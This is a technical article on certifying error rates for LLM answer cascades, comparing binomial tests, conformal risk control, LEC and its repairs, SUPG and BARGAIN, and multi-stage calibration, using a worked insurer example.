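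Dividing δ between two stages of a cascade, at 5% each, raises the minimum from 22 to 29 accepted answers per stage. The later stage needs more labelled examples. If 40% of questions reach the large model and it accepts half of them, it accepts 20% of all questions, so 29 accepted answers require 145 labelled examples. An insurer that wants a separate threshold for each group of users needs the full number for every group.

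Having the minimum number of labelled examples doesn't make certification likely. Chen and Li tried to certify answers to mathematics problems for 18 combinations of model and token limit, each at four target error rates from 10% to 30%. With 500 calibration problems from the problem set DAPO, they certified a threshold in 49 of 72 cases. With 300 from the harder Omni-MATH, they certified one in only 3 of 72, all at the 30% target. Even after training, the larger of their two base models gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on Omni-MATH under the tighter token limit.

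### What a larger set buys

Labels beyond the minimum increase coverage, because the required margin between the observed error rate and the target shrinks as the sample grows. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, a threshold that accepts 100 calibration answers can pass with an observed error rate of at most 1.0%. The limit rises to 3.0% with 300 accepted answers and to about 4.3% with 2,000. A larger sample therefore allows laxer thresholds to pass, and these accept more questions.

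The number of accepted answers needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the target, roughly quadrupling each time the gap halves. For a four-in-five chance of passing at these settings, a threshold with a true error rate of 2% needs about 180 accepted answers, one at 3% needs about 450, and one at 4% needs about 2,000.

Suppose the insurer's true accepted-error rate is 3% at a threshold that accepts 45% of questions and 4% at one that accepts 55%. Certifying the laxer threshold takes about 3,600 labels instead of 1,000, but it saves one escalation in every ten questions. If a label costs $1 and a call to the large model costs 2 cents, the extra labels pay for themselves after 1.3 million questions. If a clerk handles each escalated question for $4 instead, they pay for themselves after 6,500 questions. Many pipelines that escalate only to another model should therefore stop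 at a few hundred labels and accept the lower coverage.

Labelling costs less if reference answers already exist, because a program can then do the marking. Chen and Li put the cost of 300 calibration examples marked this way at $0.73 for one model and $1.31 for the other.

### Keeping the calibration set clean

The insurer should draw its calibration questions at random from the traffic that the pipeline will serve. Public benchmarks, complaints and cases that staff remember have different error rates from that traffic, and collecting more of them doesn't help. Kang, Gan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with image classifiers in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020). They chose thresholds for a 95% precision target using every label in the training data, but precision was 77% on photographs obscured by fog and 89% on street video from a different day.

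The calibration questions should be ones that nobody used to tune the pipeline. If the insurer writes five prompts and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the calibration set, the count it then tests is the lowest of five, and the binomial formula doesn't apply to it. The same problem arises if the insurer uses the calibration set to fit the confidence score, choose the model or set the number of retries. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) states its guarantee for the complete frozen pipeline, including the step that puts answers into a standard form. If a developer later changes how the insurer's pipeline extracts an answer from the model's text, the certificate no longer applies.

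Tuning therefore needs its own labelled data, but choosing the threshold may not, and setting aside a separate development set for it can waste labels. Suppose the insurer has 600 accepted answers in total, with α at 5% and δ at 10%.

- It can test 20 thresholds on all 600 answers, each at δ/20. A threshold then passes with up to 16 errors, or 2.7%.
- It can pick one threshold on half of the data and test only that one on the other half, at the full δ. The limit is 9 errors among 300, or 3.0%.
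- It can run fixed sequence testing on all 600, which allows 22 errors, or 3.7%.

Fixed sequence testing is the best of these if the score ranks answers sensibly, but even the Bonferroni version performs well on a short grid. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), a Bonferroni test of 20 thresholds at δ/20 each retained more answers than the paper's own method in 51 of 60 comparisons. The paper's method splits the labels between certification and calibration. It also controls risk only on average over calibration sets, while the Bonferroni test gives a high-probability guarantee.

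The guarantee covers only one certification per calibration set. If the insurer fails the test, rewrites its prompt and tries again on the same questions, each attempt can raise the chance of a false certificate by as much as δ. With δ at 10%, five attempts could bring that chance to 50%. It would be 41% if the tests were independent and every version were just over the limit.

Adding more labels and retesting after a failure also raises the chance of passing a bad threshold. Suppose a threshold has a true error rate just above 5%. The insurer tests it on 45 accepted answers, expands the sample to 77 if it fails, and expands it to 105 if it fails again. Each test has a false-pass rate of just under 10%, but the chance that at least one of them passes is nearly 18%.

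Even with fresh questions for every attempt, an insurer that keeps drawing new samples until one passes will eventually pass by luck. It therefore has to decide in advance how many attempts it will make and divide δ among them, for example 5% for a first attempt and 5% for a second. After a failed attempt, the insurer can still use the old calibration set as development data. Audits after launch also need new marks.

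*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, shows how to write down such a plan. It fixes the model, the scores and the thresholds before anyone looks at the calibration labels, and divides δ by the number of rules. Testing a second target error requires nothing extra, because the same upper bounds apply to both. If no rule qualifies, the study records the outcome as "not certified" and treats the error rate as undefined. A pipeline that accepts nothing makes no accepted errors, so reporting its error rate as 0% would make a failed calibration look perfect.

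### Conversations, agent runs and problem families

The binomial formula assumes that accepted answers are independent. Suppose the insurer collects 60 whole conversations with ten accepted answers each. If the small model gets a policy wrong at the start of a conversation, it will probably get several later answers wrong too. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers in the same conversation, the variance of the error count is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times the binomial value. A threshold with a true error rate just above 5% would have 22 or fewer errors among its 600 answers about one time in four, more than the 10% that δ allows.

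The simplest remedy is to draw single answers at random from a large log. Among 600 random draws from 200,000 answers, few will come from the same conversation, and the draws are independent however strongly the log is clustered.

If only whole conversations are available, the insurer should treat each one as a single example. It can give a conversation a loss of 1 if any accepted answer in it is wrong, and use the binomial test to bound the share of conversations that contain an error. Alternatively, it can record the share of accepted answers that are wrong in each conversation and use the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value to bound the average of these shares. That average gives a conversation with two answers the same weight as one with twenty. In both cases the sample size is 60, just above the minimum of 59 for α and δ at 5%.

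Agents that act in several steps raise a further difficulty, because the threshold changes the data. If the pipeline escalates step 2, step 3 starts from the large model's action and may be easier or harder as a result. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) studies STEPGATE, a system in which a small model proposes each action and a gate decides whether to hand that step to a larger one. He claims no finite-sample guarantee for it, partly because steps within a run aren't exchangeable, since later ones depend on earlier routing decisions and on what the tools returned. He suggests treating whole runs as the exchangeable unit instead.

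Calibrating by run requires running the agent on every calibration task at every candidate threshold, because a log recorded at one threshold doesn't show what would have happened at another. Ten thresholds and 100 tasks require 1,000 runs. Younesi's test had 100 tasks with an average of 4.1 steps, so it provides 100 units, not 410. STEPGATE completed 69 of the 100 tasks while sending 30% of actions to the larger model. The small model alone completed 48, and the larger one alone completed 82. A 10% limit on failed runs, with δ at 10%, would allow 5 failures in 100. The larger model alone failed 18 tasks, so changing the threshold was unlikely to bring this system within such a limit.

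Variants of one problem also count once. Chen and Li group related problems into families and calibrate on one generated answer per family. They note that answers from a second training run of the model don't double the number of independent families. If the insurer's staff write ten rewordings of each of 60 questions, those still count as only 60 questions. All the rewordings of a question have to go in the same set, either development or calibration. Otherwise the insurer will tune its prompt on near-copies of the questions it later tests.

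### When the marks are wrong

A certificate limits how often the people who labelled the examples would mark accepted answers wrong, which may differ from the true error rate. Suppose the insurer certifies that its staff would mark at most 5% of accepted answers wrong, and knows that staff make marking mistakes on 2% of accepted answers. In the worst case, all of those mistakes are wrong answers that staff marked as right, and the true error rate can be as high as 5% + 2% = 7%.

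The mistakes may instead fall at random on right and wrong answers. If R is the true error rate and η the rate of marking mistakes, staff will mark a share R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η of the answers as wrong. If that share is 5% and η is 2%, then R = 0.03 / 0.96, or 3.1%. The same certificate therefore caps the true error rate at 3.1% or 7%, depending on where the mistakes fall.

The higher figure is the safer assumption if staff see the model's draft before they decide, since a fluent wrong answer may persuade them. It is also safer when a stronger model marks the answers, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Under that assumption, the insurer would test against a target of 3% to promise a true error rate of 5%, which raises the minimum from 45 accepted answers to 76.

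Random labelling mistakes are a problem when the target error rate is strict. With a 1% target and δ at 5%, the insurer needs 299 accepted answers without an error. If staff mislabel 2% of answers at random, they would mark about six of 299 correct answers as wrong. More labels can't help, because the observed error rate would approach 2% even if the model made no errors.

The insurer has to estimate the rate of marking mistakes. Only wrong answers marked as right matter for the ceiling, so an expert can recheck a random sample of accepted answers that staff marked as right. If the expert finds two wrong among 300, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence is 2.1%. This bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if the total allowed failure probability is 10%, 5% remains for testing the threshold.

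### Choosing which answers to mark

Staff can mark fewer answers without weakening the guarantee. The accepted-error rate depends only on accepted answers, so they can skip every answer that scores below the lowest threshold in the grid. They can also mark from the highest score down. In the four-threshold pilot, they would first mark the 30 answers that score 0.95 or higher, run the test, and mark the next 30 only if it passes. If the lowest threshold, 0.80, accepts 60% of questions, the pilot contained 250 questions and staff marked at most 150 of them. The search ends at the same threshold as it would if they had marked all 250.

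A sample of answers picked because they look doubtful has a higher error rate than the traffic. The insurer can correct for this if it knows each answer's chance of selection and weights the marks accordingly. SUPG, a method by Kang and colleagues for finding rare records in a large collection, makes this correction. A cheap model scores every record, and an *oracle*, either a person or an expensive model, labels a limited number of them. The user sets a minimum for precision, the share of returned records that match, or for recall, the share of matches that the system returns. If accepting a record means returning it as a match, a precision of 90% is an accepted-error rate of 10%.

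Hummingbirds appear in 50 of the 50,000 images in one of Kang and colleagues' datasets, so a uniform sample of 1,000 would contain about one hummingbird image. Their method, SUPG, gives each record a chance of selection proportional to the square root of its score, and mixes in 10% uniform sampling in case the scores are misleading. Sampling in proportion to the score itself would rely too heavily on the scores. Kang and colleagues prove that the square root minimises the variance of the weighted estimate when the scores are accurate probabilities.

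For a precision target, SUPG uses half its labels to find an upper bound on the number of matches. This rules out thresholds so low that they would return too many records to reach the target. It uses the other half to test the remaining thresholds. It divides δ between the two stages, then divides the second stage's share among the thresholds being tested. At 8 cents a label, 1,000 labels for the hummingbird search cost $80, compared with $4,000 for labelling every image.

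SUPG's weakness is that its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. The exact binomial bound requires uniform sampling, so Kang and colleagues use a normal approximation, which they found adequate above 100 samples. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) constructed a counterexample by relabelling a block of 100 images as matches and varying the block's position in the score ranking. With δ at 10%, SUPG missed its target in more than 75% of runs in some of these settings.

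BARGAIN samples uniformly at random, but only from records that score above the threshold being tested. It starts at the strictest of 20 thresholds. After each label, it runs a test that stays valid no matter how often the results are checked. When the test passes, BARGAIN moves to the next threshold down. When further sampling no longer seems worthwhile, it stops and returns the last threshold that passed. As in fixed sequence testing, δ doesn't have to be divided among the thresholds.

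The test tracks a number that starts at 1. Each agreement between the cheap model and the oracle multiplies it by a factor above 1, and each disagreement by a factor below 1. If the true agreement rate is below the target, the number tends not to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. With a 90% target and δ at 10%, it has to reach 10. The largest permissible factor for an agreement is 1/0.9, which takes 22 agreements in a row to reach 10, the same minimum as before. But with a factor that large, one disagreement would reduce the number to zero permanently. A practical test uses smaller factors and needs more labels, in exchange for being able to check the result after each label.

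Zeighami and colleagues ran BARGAIN on four text collections of 855 to 1,000 documents, with GPT-4o-mini as the cheap model and GPT-4o as the oracle. They set a target of 90% agreement with GPT-4o and a δ of 10%. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o calls each method avoided, after subtracting the calls used to label calibration examples.

| Collection | SUPG | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, one per predicted class |
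|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 3.2 | 41.8 | 36.7 |
| Court opinions | 24.4 | 48.0 | 58.6 |
| Screenplays | 1.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia discussions | 4.4 | 48.1 | 42.9 |

Across these and four larger datasets, savings averaged 35% with SUPG and 65% with the version of BARGAIN that sets a threshold per class. SUPG was not designed for accuracy targets, so Zeighami and colleagues adapted it, though they used the best of ten label budgets for it. On the screenplays, a single threshold saved nothing.

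BARGAIN's guarantee holds for finite samples, but it covers agreement with GPT-4o on one fixed collection. The insurer could apply the same procedure to a large pool of logged questions. Staff would replace GPT-4o and mark answers only until the search stopped. Random draws from the pool would represent future questions as well as the pool does.

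## Bounding the average error instead

To keep the chance of a bad calibration below δ, the tests so far require the insurer to leave a margin between the observed error rate and the target. *Conformal risk control*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, needs almost no margin because it bounds the error only on average.

Suppose the insurer wants to limit the error contribution, the share of all questions that the small model both accepts and gets wrong. It marks n questions and counts, for each threshold λ, the number k(λ) of wrong answers that the model would accept. It then takes the lowest threshold at which

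(k(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This adds one imaginary question to the sample and assumes that the model accepts it and gets it wrong. The observed error rate, k(λ)/n, can then be at most α − (1 − α)/n. With 1,000 questions and a 10% target, the insurer needs an observed rate of at most 9.91%, which allows 99 errors. It doesn't have to choose a δ, compute a p-value or write down a grid. If mistakes vary in severity, with a largest possible loss of B, the insurer adds B to the total loss instead of 1.

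### Why one imaginary error is enough

The proof compares the insurer's threshold with one that it could compute only if it already had the next question and its mark.

1. Put the n calibration questions and the next question into one pool. Let λ* be the lowest threshold at which the model accepts wrong answers to at most (n + 1)α questions in the pool.
2. The insurer's threshold is at least as strict as λ*. Its calibration count leaves room for one more error, and the next question can add at most one, so the whole pool meets the limit at the insurer's threshold. Since λ* is the lowest threshold at which this happens, it can't be higher.
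3. The value of λ* depends on the pool as a whole and not on which question came last. Under exchangeability, any of the n + 1 questions is equally likely to be the last. The chance that the model accepts a wrong answer to the last one at λ* is therefore the average share of such answers in the pool, which is at most α.
4. Moving up from λ* to the insurer's stricter threshold can turn an accepted wrong answer into an escalated one, but never the reverse. The chance of an accepted error on the next question is therefore at most α at the insurer's threshold too.

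The proof requires exchangeability but not independence. Its last step also requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, which is true of a single model's error contribution. Sun and colleagues build on the same method to handle three-stage cascades.

At a 5% target, the rule needs only 19 marked questions to return a threshold, while the exact test needs 45 at a δ of 10%. But if the model is wrong often enough for the limit to matter, the true contribution would exceed 11% in one out of ten calibrations with 19 questions.

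### One solution per problem

Chen and Li apply conformal risk control to a model that writes a single solution to a mathematics problem within a hard length limit. The system then submits or withholds the answer based on a score. The score is the average *surprise* of the most surprising tenth of the tokens in the final explanation and answer, where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A low score means high confidence. Computing the score requires no second sample and no separate model to check the answer.

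With 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%, (n + 1)α is 301 × 0.065 = 19.565, which rounds down to 19. The cut-off is the 19th-highest confidence among the wrong answers, and the system submits only answers with confidence strictly above it. At most 18 wrong calibration answers can pass, or 6.0% of the 300. If the model gave fewer than 19 wrong answers, the system would submit every valid answer. An exact binomial test with δ at 10% would allow only 13 errors.

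With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, calibration cut wrong submissions on Omni-MATH from 30.3% of all problems to 5.8%. On DAPO the rate was 7.1%, above the target. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which bounds the average error. With this target and a few hundred calibration problems, the error rate exceeds the target for roughly four in ten calibration sets, and testing on 500 problems adds more noise.

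These percentages are shares of all problems. On Omni-MATH, the system submitted right answers to about 16.6% of problems and wrong answers to 5.8%, so about one in four submitted answers was wrong. On DAPO, about one in six submitted answers was wrong.

### When a stricter threshold raises the error rate

Conformal risk control doesn't apply directly to the accepted-error rate, because the number of accepted answers changes along with the number of errors. Suppose that out of 200 questions the small model accepts 100 at a threshold of 0.80 and gets 5 of them wrong. At 0.85 it accepts 80, and the 20 answers it no longer accepts were all correct, so the error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%.

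| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Error contribution | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 5 | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.85 | 80 | 5 | 2.5% | 6.25% |

The stricter threshold breaks a 5% limit that the laxer one met. The last step of the proof then fails because a threshold above λ* is no longer guaranteed to be as safe as λ*.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, a paper first released in December 2025, remove the changing denominator by rewriting the condition. The accepted-error rate times the coverage is the error contribution, so multiplying both sides of "rate ≤ α" by the coverage and moving everything to the left gives

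E[accepted × (wrong − α)] ≤ 0,

where "accepted" and "wrong" are each 1 if true and 0 if not, and E is the expected value. The two conditions are equivalent whenever the model accepts anything at all. At a 5% target, an accepted wrong answer counts +0.95, an accepted right answer −0.05 and an escalated question 0, so 19 right answers make up for one wrong one.

For a finite sample, LEC chooses the lowest threshold at which these values sum to −1 or less over the calibration set. If the model accepts m calibration answers and gets k of them wrong, the condition is k ≤ αm − 1. LEC allows up to 29 errors in the insurer's 600 accepted answers, compared with 22 under the exact test and 30 under the observed error rate alone.

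Wang and colleagues tested the rule on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA with eight language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, over 500 random splits. The average error stayed just below the target. With OpenChat-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, for example, it was 4.97% against a target of 5%. On TriviaQA at the same target, LEC's threshold accepted 71.9% of the right answers from Qwen2.5-14B, while a threshold set with a Clopper-Pearson bound accepted 62.4%. At a 10% target, both accepted nearly all of the right answers.

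### Two models with one error budget

LEC also has a version for a small model followed by a large one. Each model has its own threshold, and the system abstains if neither is confident enough. LEC sums the values over both models, and the total must again be −1 or less. Among the threshold pairs that meet this condition, it uses the one that accepts the most calibration questions.

Suppose the insurer's small model accepts 600 questions with 30 errors, and its large model accepts another 200 with 9 errors. Together they make 39 errors on 800 accepted answers, which just meets the limit of 0.05 × 800 − 1 = 39. The small model alone would have failed, with 30 errors against a limit of 29. The guarantee therefore applies to all delivered answers together, so one model can exceed 5% if the other stays below it.

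Wang and colleagues also tried calibrating each model separately at the same target, but the whole system then missed that target. This is probably because a threshold set for the large model on all questions is too lax for the harder ones that the small model passes to it.

Their results also show that routing can gain little over a single model. On CommonsenseQA at a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B alone accepted 33.4%, and the two together accepted 33.9%. The smaller model kept 17.4% of the questions, and the cascade sent the other 82.6% to the larger one. With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, the pair accepted 51.0%, against 50.7% for Qwen2.5-7B alone, and still sent more than half of the questions to the second model. Such small gains are a reason for operators to compare a calibrated cascade with each of its models alone before paying for both.

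### The gap in LEC's proof

LEC's proof needs a correction. It averages the values of the calibration questions and the next question at the chosen threshold, and treats this average as the next question's expected value. Exchangeability doesn't justify that step, because the rule chose the threshold based on how well the calibration questions did at it, without using the next question. Conformal risk control avoids this problem by using λ* and a loss that never rises with the threshold. LEC's values can rise, because a stricter threshold can drop a right answer and change its value from −α to 0.

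Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, pointed out that the finite-sample theorem of conformal risk control requires such a loss and so doesn't cover LEC's loss. That left open whether the rule could miss its target on average. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, which has the same first author as LEC, shows with an exact counterexample that it can.

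In the counterexample, the most confident 10% of answers are all correct, the next 10% all wrong, the next 40% all correct and the last 40% all wrong. Accepting the top 60% would give an error rate of one in six, below the 20% target, but accepting any more would add only errors. A set of 25 calibration questions can fall into the four bands in 3,276 ways, and adding up the risk over all of them gives an accepted-error rate of 20.8%. That is the rate for LEC's published algorithm, which sets the threshold at the score of a calibration answer. LEC's formula, read literally, lets the threshold move down to the next calibration score, which raises the rate to 25.0%.

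LEC's finite-sample guarantee is false as stated, although the rewriting is correct and the rule doesn't fail on every population. The proof of the two-model version relies on the same step, so that proof is also invalid, but the counterexample concerns a single model.

On real questions, LEC usually meets its target or misses it by little. In the same paper's tests on three question sets, with four models and five targets, the error over 100 random splits exceeded the target in 21 of the 60 settings. In 18 of these, the excess was about 0.3 percentage points or less. LEC is least reliable when it accepts few answers. In the other three settings, all on TriviaQA at a 5% target, it accepted fewer than 9% of questions and the error reached 6.3% to 7.3%.

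### Two attempts at a repair

Lin and Dong require the total to be low enough at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one, with a small correction that vanishes as the calibration set grows. They claim control only in the limit of large samples and say explicitly that this isn't a finite-sample guarantee. The result also requires independent draws and a share of accepted answers that doesn't shrink to zero.

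The rule as printed, like the formula in COIN, has a problem at the strictest thresholds. At a 15% target, the total must be about −0.85 or lower at every threshold. The strictest threshold may accept only one answer, which contributes −0.15 at best, so the rule accepts nothing unless at least six right answers tie for the highest score. Yet Lin and Dong report accepting 43% to 62% of questions in their main experiments. They also report a version without the requirement on stricter thresholds, which is almost the same rule as LEC but with a limit of −0.85 instead of −1. On the question set CoQA, this version exceeded the target in 65% of splits, compared with 25.5% for LEC. Their warning about the assumptions is sound, but we can't tell from their measurements which method is better.

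The stability-compensated method, SC-LEC, gives a finite-sample result by limiting its search for a threshold. It first uses separate labels to find a strict threshold, the *anchor*, at which the expected value of "accepted × (wrong − α)" is at most −η. The *margin* η leaves room for later errors. The method then uses fresh calibration labels to look for a laxer threshold that accepts at most h more calibration answers than the anchor does.

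The size of h follows from the worst case. The next question falls among the extra answers with a chance of at most h/(n + 1), and an error there costs 1 − α. If this cost stays within the reserve, the expected value stays at or below zero, so

h ≤ (n + 1)η / (1 − α),

apart from a small allowance for the chance that the anchor looks bad on the fresh labels. In one calibration with 2,738 questions, a 20% target and a margin of about 0.081, h was 275. A second variant of SC-LEC bounds how far the threshold would move if one question were left out, but it allows no more extra answers than the direct version at targets up to one third.

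With Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA at a 20% target, the anchor accepted 67.3% of questions and the direct version accepted 77.5%. The error rate among the added answers was 23.4%, which is above the target, but the reserve covered the excess and the overall error was 7.8%.

The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the labels used to certify the anchor, the accepted-error rate is at most α on average over the final calibration. But if the certificate is valid, the anchor already meets the target as a fixed threshold with the same probability. Searching beyond the anchor therefore gives up a high-probability guarantee in exchange for more coverage.

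### A guarantee for the kept answers only

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* also reports a cascade on CommonsenseQA, in which Qwen2.5-7B answers first and passes doubtful questions to Qwen2.5-32B. At a target of 20%, the direct version escalated 32.77% of questions. The error was 8.03% among the answers the small model kept and 16.10% for the whole system.

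The guarantee covers only the 8.03% error rate. The kept answers contributed about 5.4 percentage points to the overall error, and the other 10.7 came from escalated questions, of which the large model got about a third wrong. A weaker model in its place could have pushed the overall error above 20% without violating the guarantee.

The measured result is good. Qwen2.5-32B alone gets about 16.0% of these questions wrong, and the cascade nearly matched it with a third of the calls. But the paper computed these figures from stored answers and didn't measure running time or money saved.

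### What the weaker promise buys

The table shows the gain from an average guarantee on the error contribution. It lists how many accepted errors each method allows at a 5% target, and how often conformal risk control picks a threshold whose true contribution exceeds 5%. The calculation assumes independent questions, distinct scores and a model that is wrong often enough for the limit to matter.

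| Marked questions | Errors allowed, average guarantee | Errors allowed, exact test with δ = 10% | Calibrations that miss, average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 44% |
| 300 | 14 | 9 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 40 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 499 | 471 | 49% |

Marking more questions makes the misses smaller but not rarer. With 100 marked questions, one calibration in ten ends with a true contribution above 7.8%. That figure falls to 5.9% with 1,000 questions and 5.3% with 10,000. The weaker guarantee's advantage in allowed errors also shrinks, so it adds the most coverage when few questions are marked, which is also when a single calibration is least reliable.

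For the accepted-error rate, the comparison depends on whether the insurer requires a proof. The next table shows the percentage of CommonsenseQA questions accepted with Qwen2.5-7B. LEC and Learn then Test each used 2,738 labels, while SC-LEC used 6,572. Learn then Test ran exact tests on 20 thresholds, with a Bonferroni correction and δ set to 5%.

| Target | LEC | Learn then Test | SC-LEC, direct version |
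|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56.3 | 44.0 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 73.6 | 64.7 | 49.3 |
| 15% | 87.5 | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| 20% | 99.8 | 93.0 | 67.2 |

LEC accepts 7 to 12 percentage points more questions than Learn then Test, but without a valid guarantee. SC-LEC has a proof but accepts the fewest questions. Part of the shortfall comes from its anchor, which in the table is the threshold with the largest certified margin. Choosing the most permissive certified threshold instead raises the 67.2% acceptance rate to 93.1%, which only matches Learn then Test.

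An insurer that wants to bound the accepted-error rate should therefore use the exact test, even if an average guarantee would be enough. No one has yet proved that the weaker guarantee safely allows more coverage here.

The average guarantee on the error contribution is enough for an insurer that recalibrates often and has a yearly limit on wrong answers. Suppose it marks 1,000 fresh questions every month. Each month's true contribution varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Over twelve months of equal traffic, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.2 points, so the yearly figure would rarely exceed 5.4%.

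## Calibrating several stages together

When the large model also has a threshold, the insurer cannot set the two thresholds independently, because the first determines which questions the large model receives. Jung and colleagues therefore calibrate one stage at a time, in the order the models answer.

1. Divide δ by the number of stages, K.
2. Set the first model's threshold by fixed sequence testing on the whole calibration set, at level δ/K.
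3. Remove every calibration question that the first model accepts at this threshold.
4. Set the second model's threshold on the remaining questions, again at level δ/K, and continue in the same way to the last stage.

### Why the stage guarantees combine

Each stage's accepted-error rate, R₁ to R_K, is the share of wrong answers among those it accepts from the questions that reach it. Every accepted answer comes from exactly one stage, so the cascade's accepted-error rate is a weighted average,

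R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K,

where w₁ to w_K are the stages' shares of all accepted answers. An average can't exceed its largest term. If the small model accepts 600 answers with 24 errors (4%) and the large model accepts 200 with 9 errors (4.5%), the cascade makes 33 errors in 800, or 4.1%.

The cascade can therefore miss the target only if at least one stage misses it. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, whether or not they are independent. With K stages at δ/K each, the cascade's chance of missing the target is at most δ.

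Both steps make the bound somewhat loose. A cascade can meet its target even when one stage misses its own, and two stages may miss on the same calibration set, which the sum then counts twice.

### What is left for the later stages

Suppose the insurer adds a third, still stronger model and marks 1,000 questions, with α at 5% and δ at 10%. Each stage gets a failure probability of 3.3%. The table shows how many errors a stage can make on its accepted calibration answers and still pass.

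| Stage | Questions reaching it | Accepted | Errors allowed | Observed error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| Large model | 400 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Third model | 200 | 80 | 0 | 0% |

The margin grows from stage to stage while the questions get harder. Even if the third model's true error rate were 1%, it would get all 80 answers right 45% of the time. To allow it the same 3.3% as the small model, the insurer would need 600 accepted answers at the third stage and would have to mark 7,500 questions to get them.

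The calibration set shrinks less when the early stages accept few examples. In Jung and colleagues' cascade for judging summaries, the first judge accepts about 16% of examples, which leaves roughly 420 of the 500 calibration examples for the second judge and about 340 for the third.

If a stage has no certified threshold, it accepts nothing and passes every question on, so the next stage is calibrated on the same questions. The guarantee still holds, because a stage that accepts nothing has a weight of zero in the average. But the insurer would be paying for answers it never uses, so it should remove the failed model from the cascade. It can give that model's share of δ to another stage only if it wrote down a rule for doing so before seeing the marks.

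A stage that accepts few answers may also cost more than it saves. Dou and colleagues calculate the break-even point for two models. If a small-model call costs c₁ and a large-model call costs c₂, the cascade costs c₁ + c₂(1 − p) per question, where p is the share of questions the small model accepts. This is less than c₂ only if p exceeds c₁/c₂. For example, a small model that costs a tenth as much as the large one must accept more than 10% of questions to save money.

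### Using the same labels twice

The stage-by-stage method has a weak point because the insurer chose the small model's threshold using the marks on the same calibration set it uses for the large model. If the threshold had been fixed in advance, the questions the small model rejects would be independent draws from the population of rejected questions, and the number of errors the large model makes on them would follow a binomial distribution. Because the threshold depends on the marks, that isn't guaranteed.

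Suppose the search for the small model's threshold passes at 0.90 and fails at 0.80. The test at 0.90 used only answers that scored 0.90 or higher, and their questions have left the set. The test at 0.80 also used answers that scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and their questions are still in the set when the insurer calibrates the large model. Those remaining questions are no longer a random sample, because the test at 0.80 is more likely to fail when the small model happens to do badly on them. Questions whose answers scored below 0.80 are unaffected, since neither test used them.

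The binomial argument is therefore not exact at the later stages. In their proof, Jung and colleagues give each stage a failure probability of δ/K but do not address this reuse.

The direction of the error depends on how the two models' mistakes are related. Usually a question the small model gets wrong is also harder for the large one. Testing the large model on the leftover questions then makes it look worse than it is, so its test is stricter than necessary. If the large model tends to be right exactly where the small one is wrong, testing it on the leftover questions makes it look better than it is.

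An artificial example shows that the chance of a false certificate can then exceed δ/K. In this example, α is 5%, the failure probability is 5% for each of two stages, and the calibration set divides as follows.

- The small model gives 850 answers that score 0.90 or higher, all of them correct.
- It gives 34 that score between 0.80 and 0.90. On these questions exactly one of the two models is right.
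- It gives 59 that score below 0.80.

The large model has a single candidate threshold, at which it accepts everything it receives. Its true error rate is just above 5% in both lower groups, so it should fail its test. The small model gets all 34 middle questions wrong 17.5% of the time. In that case its threshold does not drop to 0.80, and the large model receives 93 questions, including those 34, which it got right. It passes if it makes at most one error on the other 59, which happens 19.9% of the time. In the remaining 82.5% of cases, the small model's threshold drops to 0.80, and the large model receives only the 59 questions. It must then get all of them right to pass, which happens 4.8% of the time. The total probability of a false certificate is 0.175 × 0.199 + 0.825 × 0.048, or about 7.5% instead of 5%.

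Such a coincidence can occur in more places when the small model has more candidate thresholds. The only bound that holds for every population is the second stage's failure probability multiplied by the number of thresholds at which the first search could stop. With 20 thresholds and a failure probability of 5%, that bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Real cascades are unlikely to fail nearly that often. With δ at 10%, the cascades of Jung and colleagues met their targets in 90.2% to 91.0% of random splits on three datasets.

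Using fresh questions for each stage removes the problem. The insurer fixes the small model's threshold, runs a new sample through the small model, and calibrates the large model on the questions that the small model rejects. If staff mark each answer separately, this requires no more marks than reusing the first sample, because they mark only the large model's answers in the new sample. The insurer does pay for extra model calls. Fresh questions require more labels when one label can serve every stage, as when a human verdict on two summaries is used to calibrate every judge in a cascade.

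For two models followed by a clerk, the insurer can also use a single calibration set for both models. It calibrates the large model only on questions that score below 0.80, the threshold that failed in the example. In use, it sends questions that score between 0.80 and 0.90 directly to the clerk. The large model's test is then exact, provided the threshold search ran from strict to lax and stopped at its first failure. If the grid of thresholds is fine, few questions score in that range.

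### Testing all the thresholds as one vector

Learn then Test avoids the reuse problem by treating a complete set of thresholds, such as (0.85, 0.70, 0.60), as one candidate. The original method, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, already allows such *threshold vectors*. For each vector on a grid fixed in advance, the null hypothesis is that the whole cascade's accepted-error rate exceeds α. The insurer runs the cascade with that vector on every calibration question, counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, and computes one binomial p-value.

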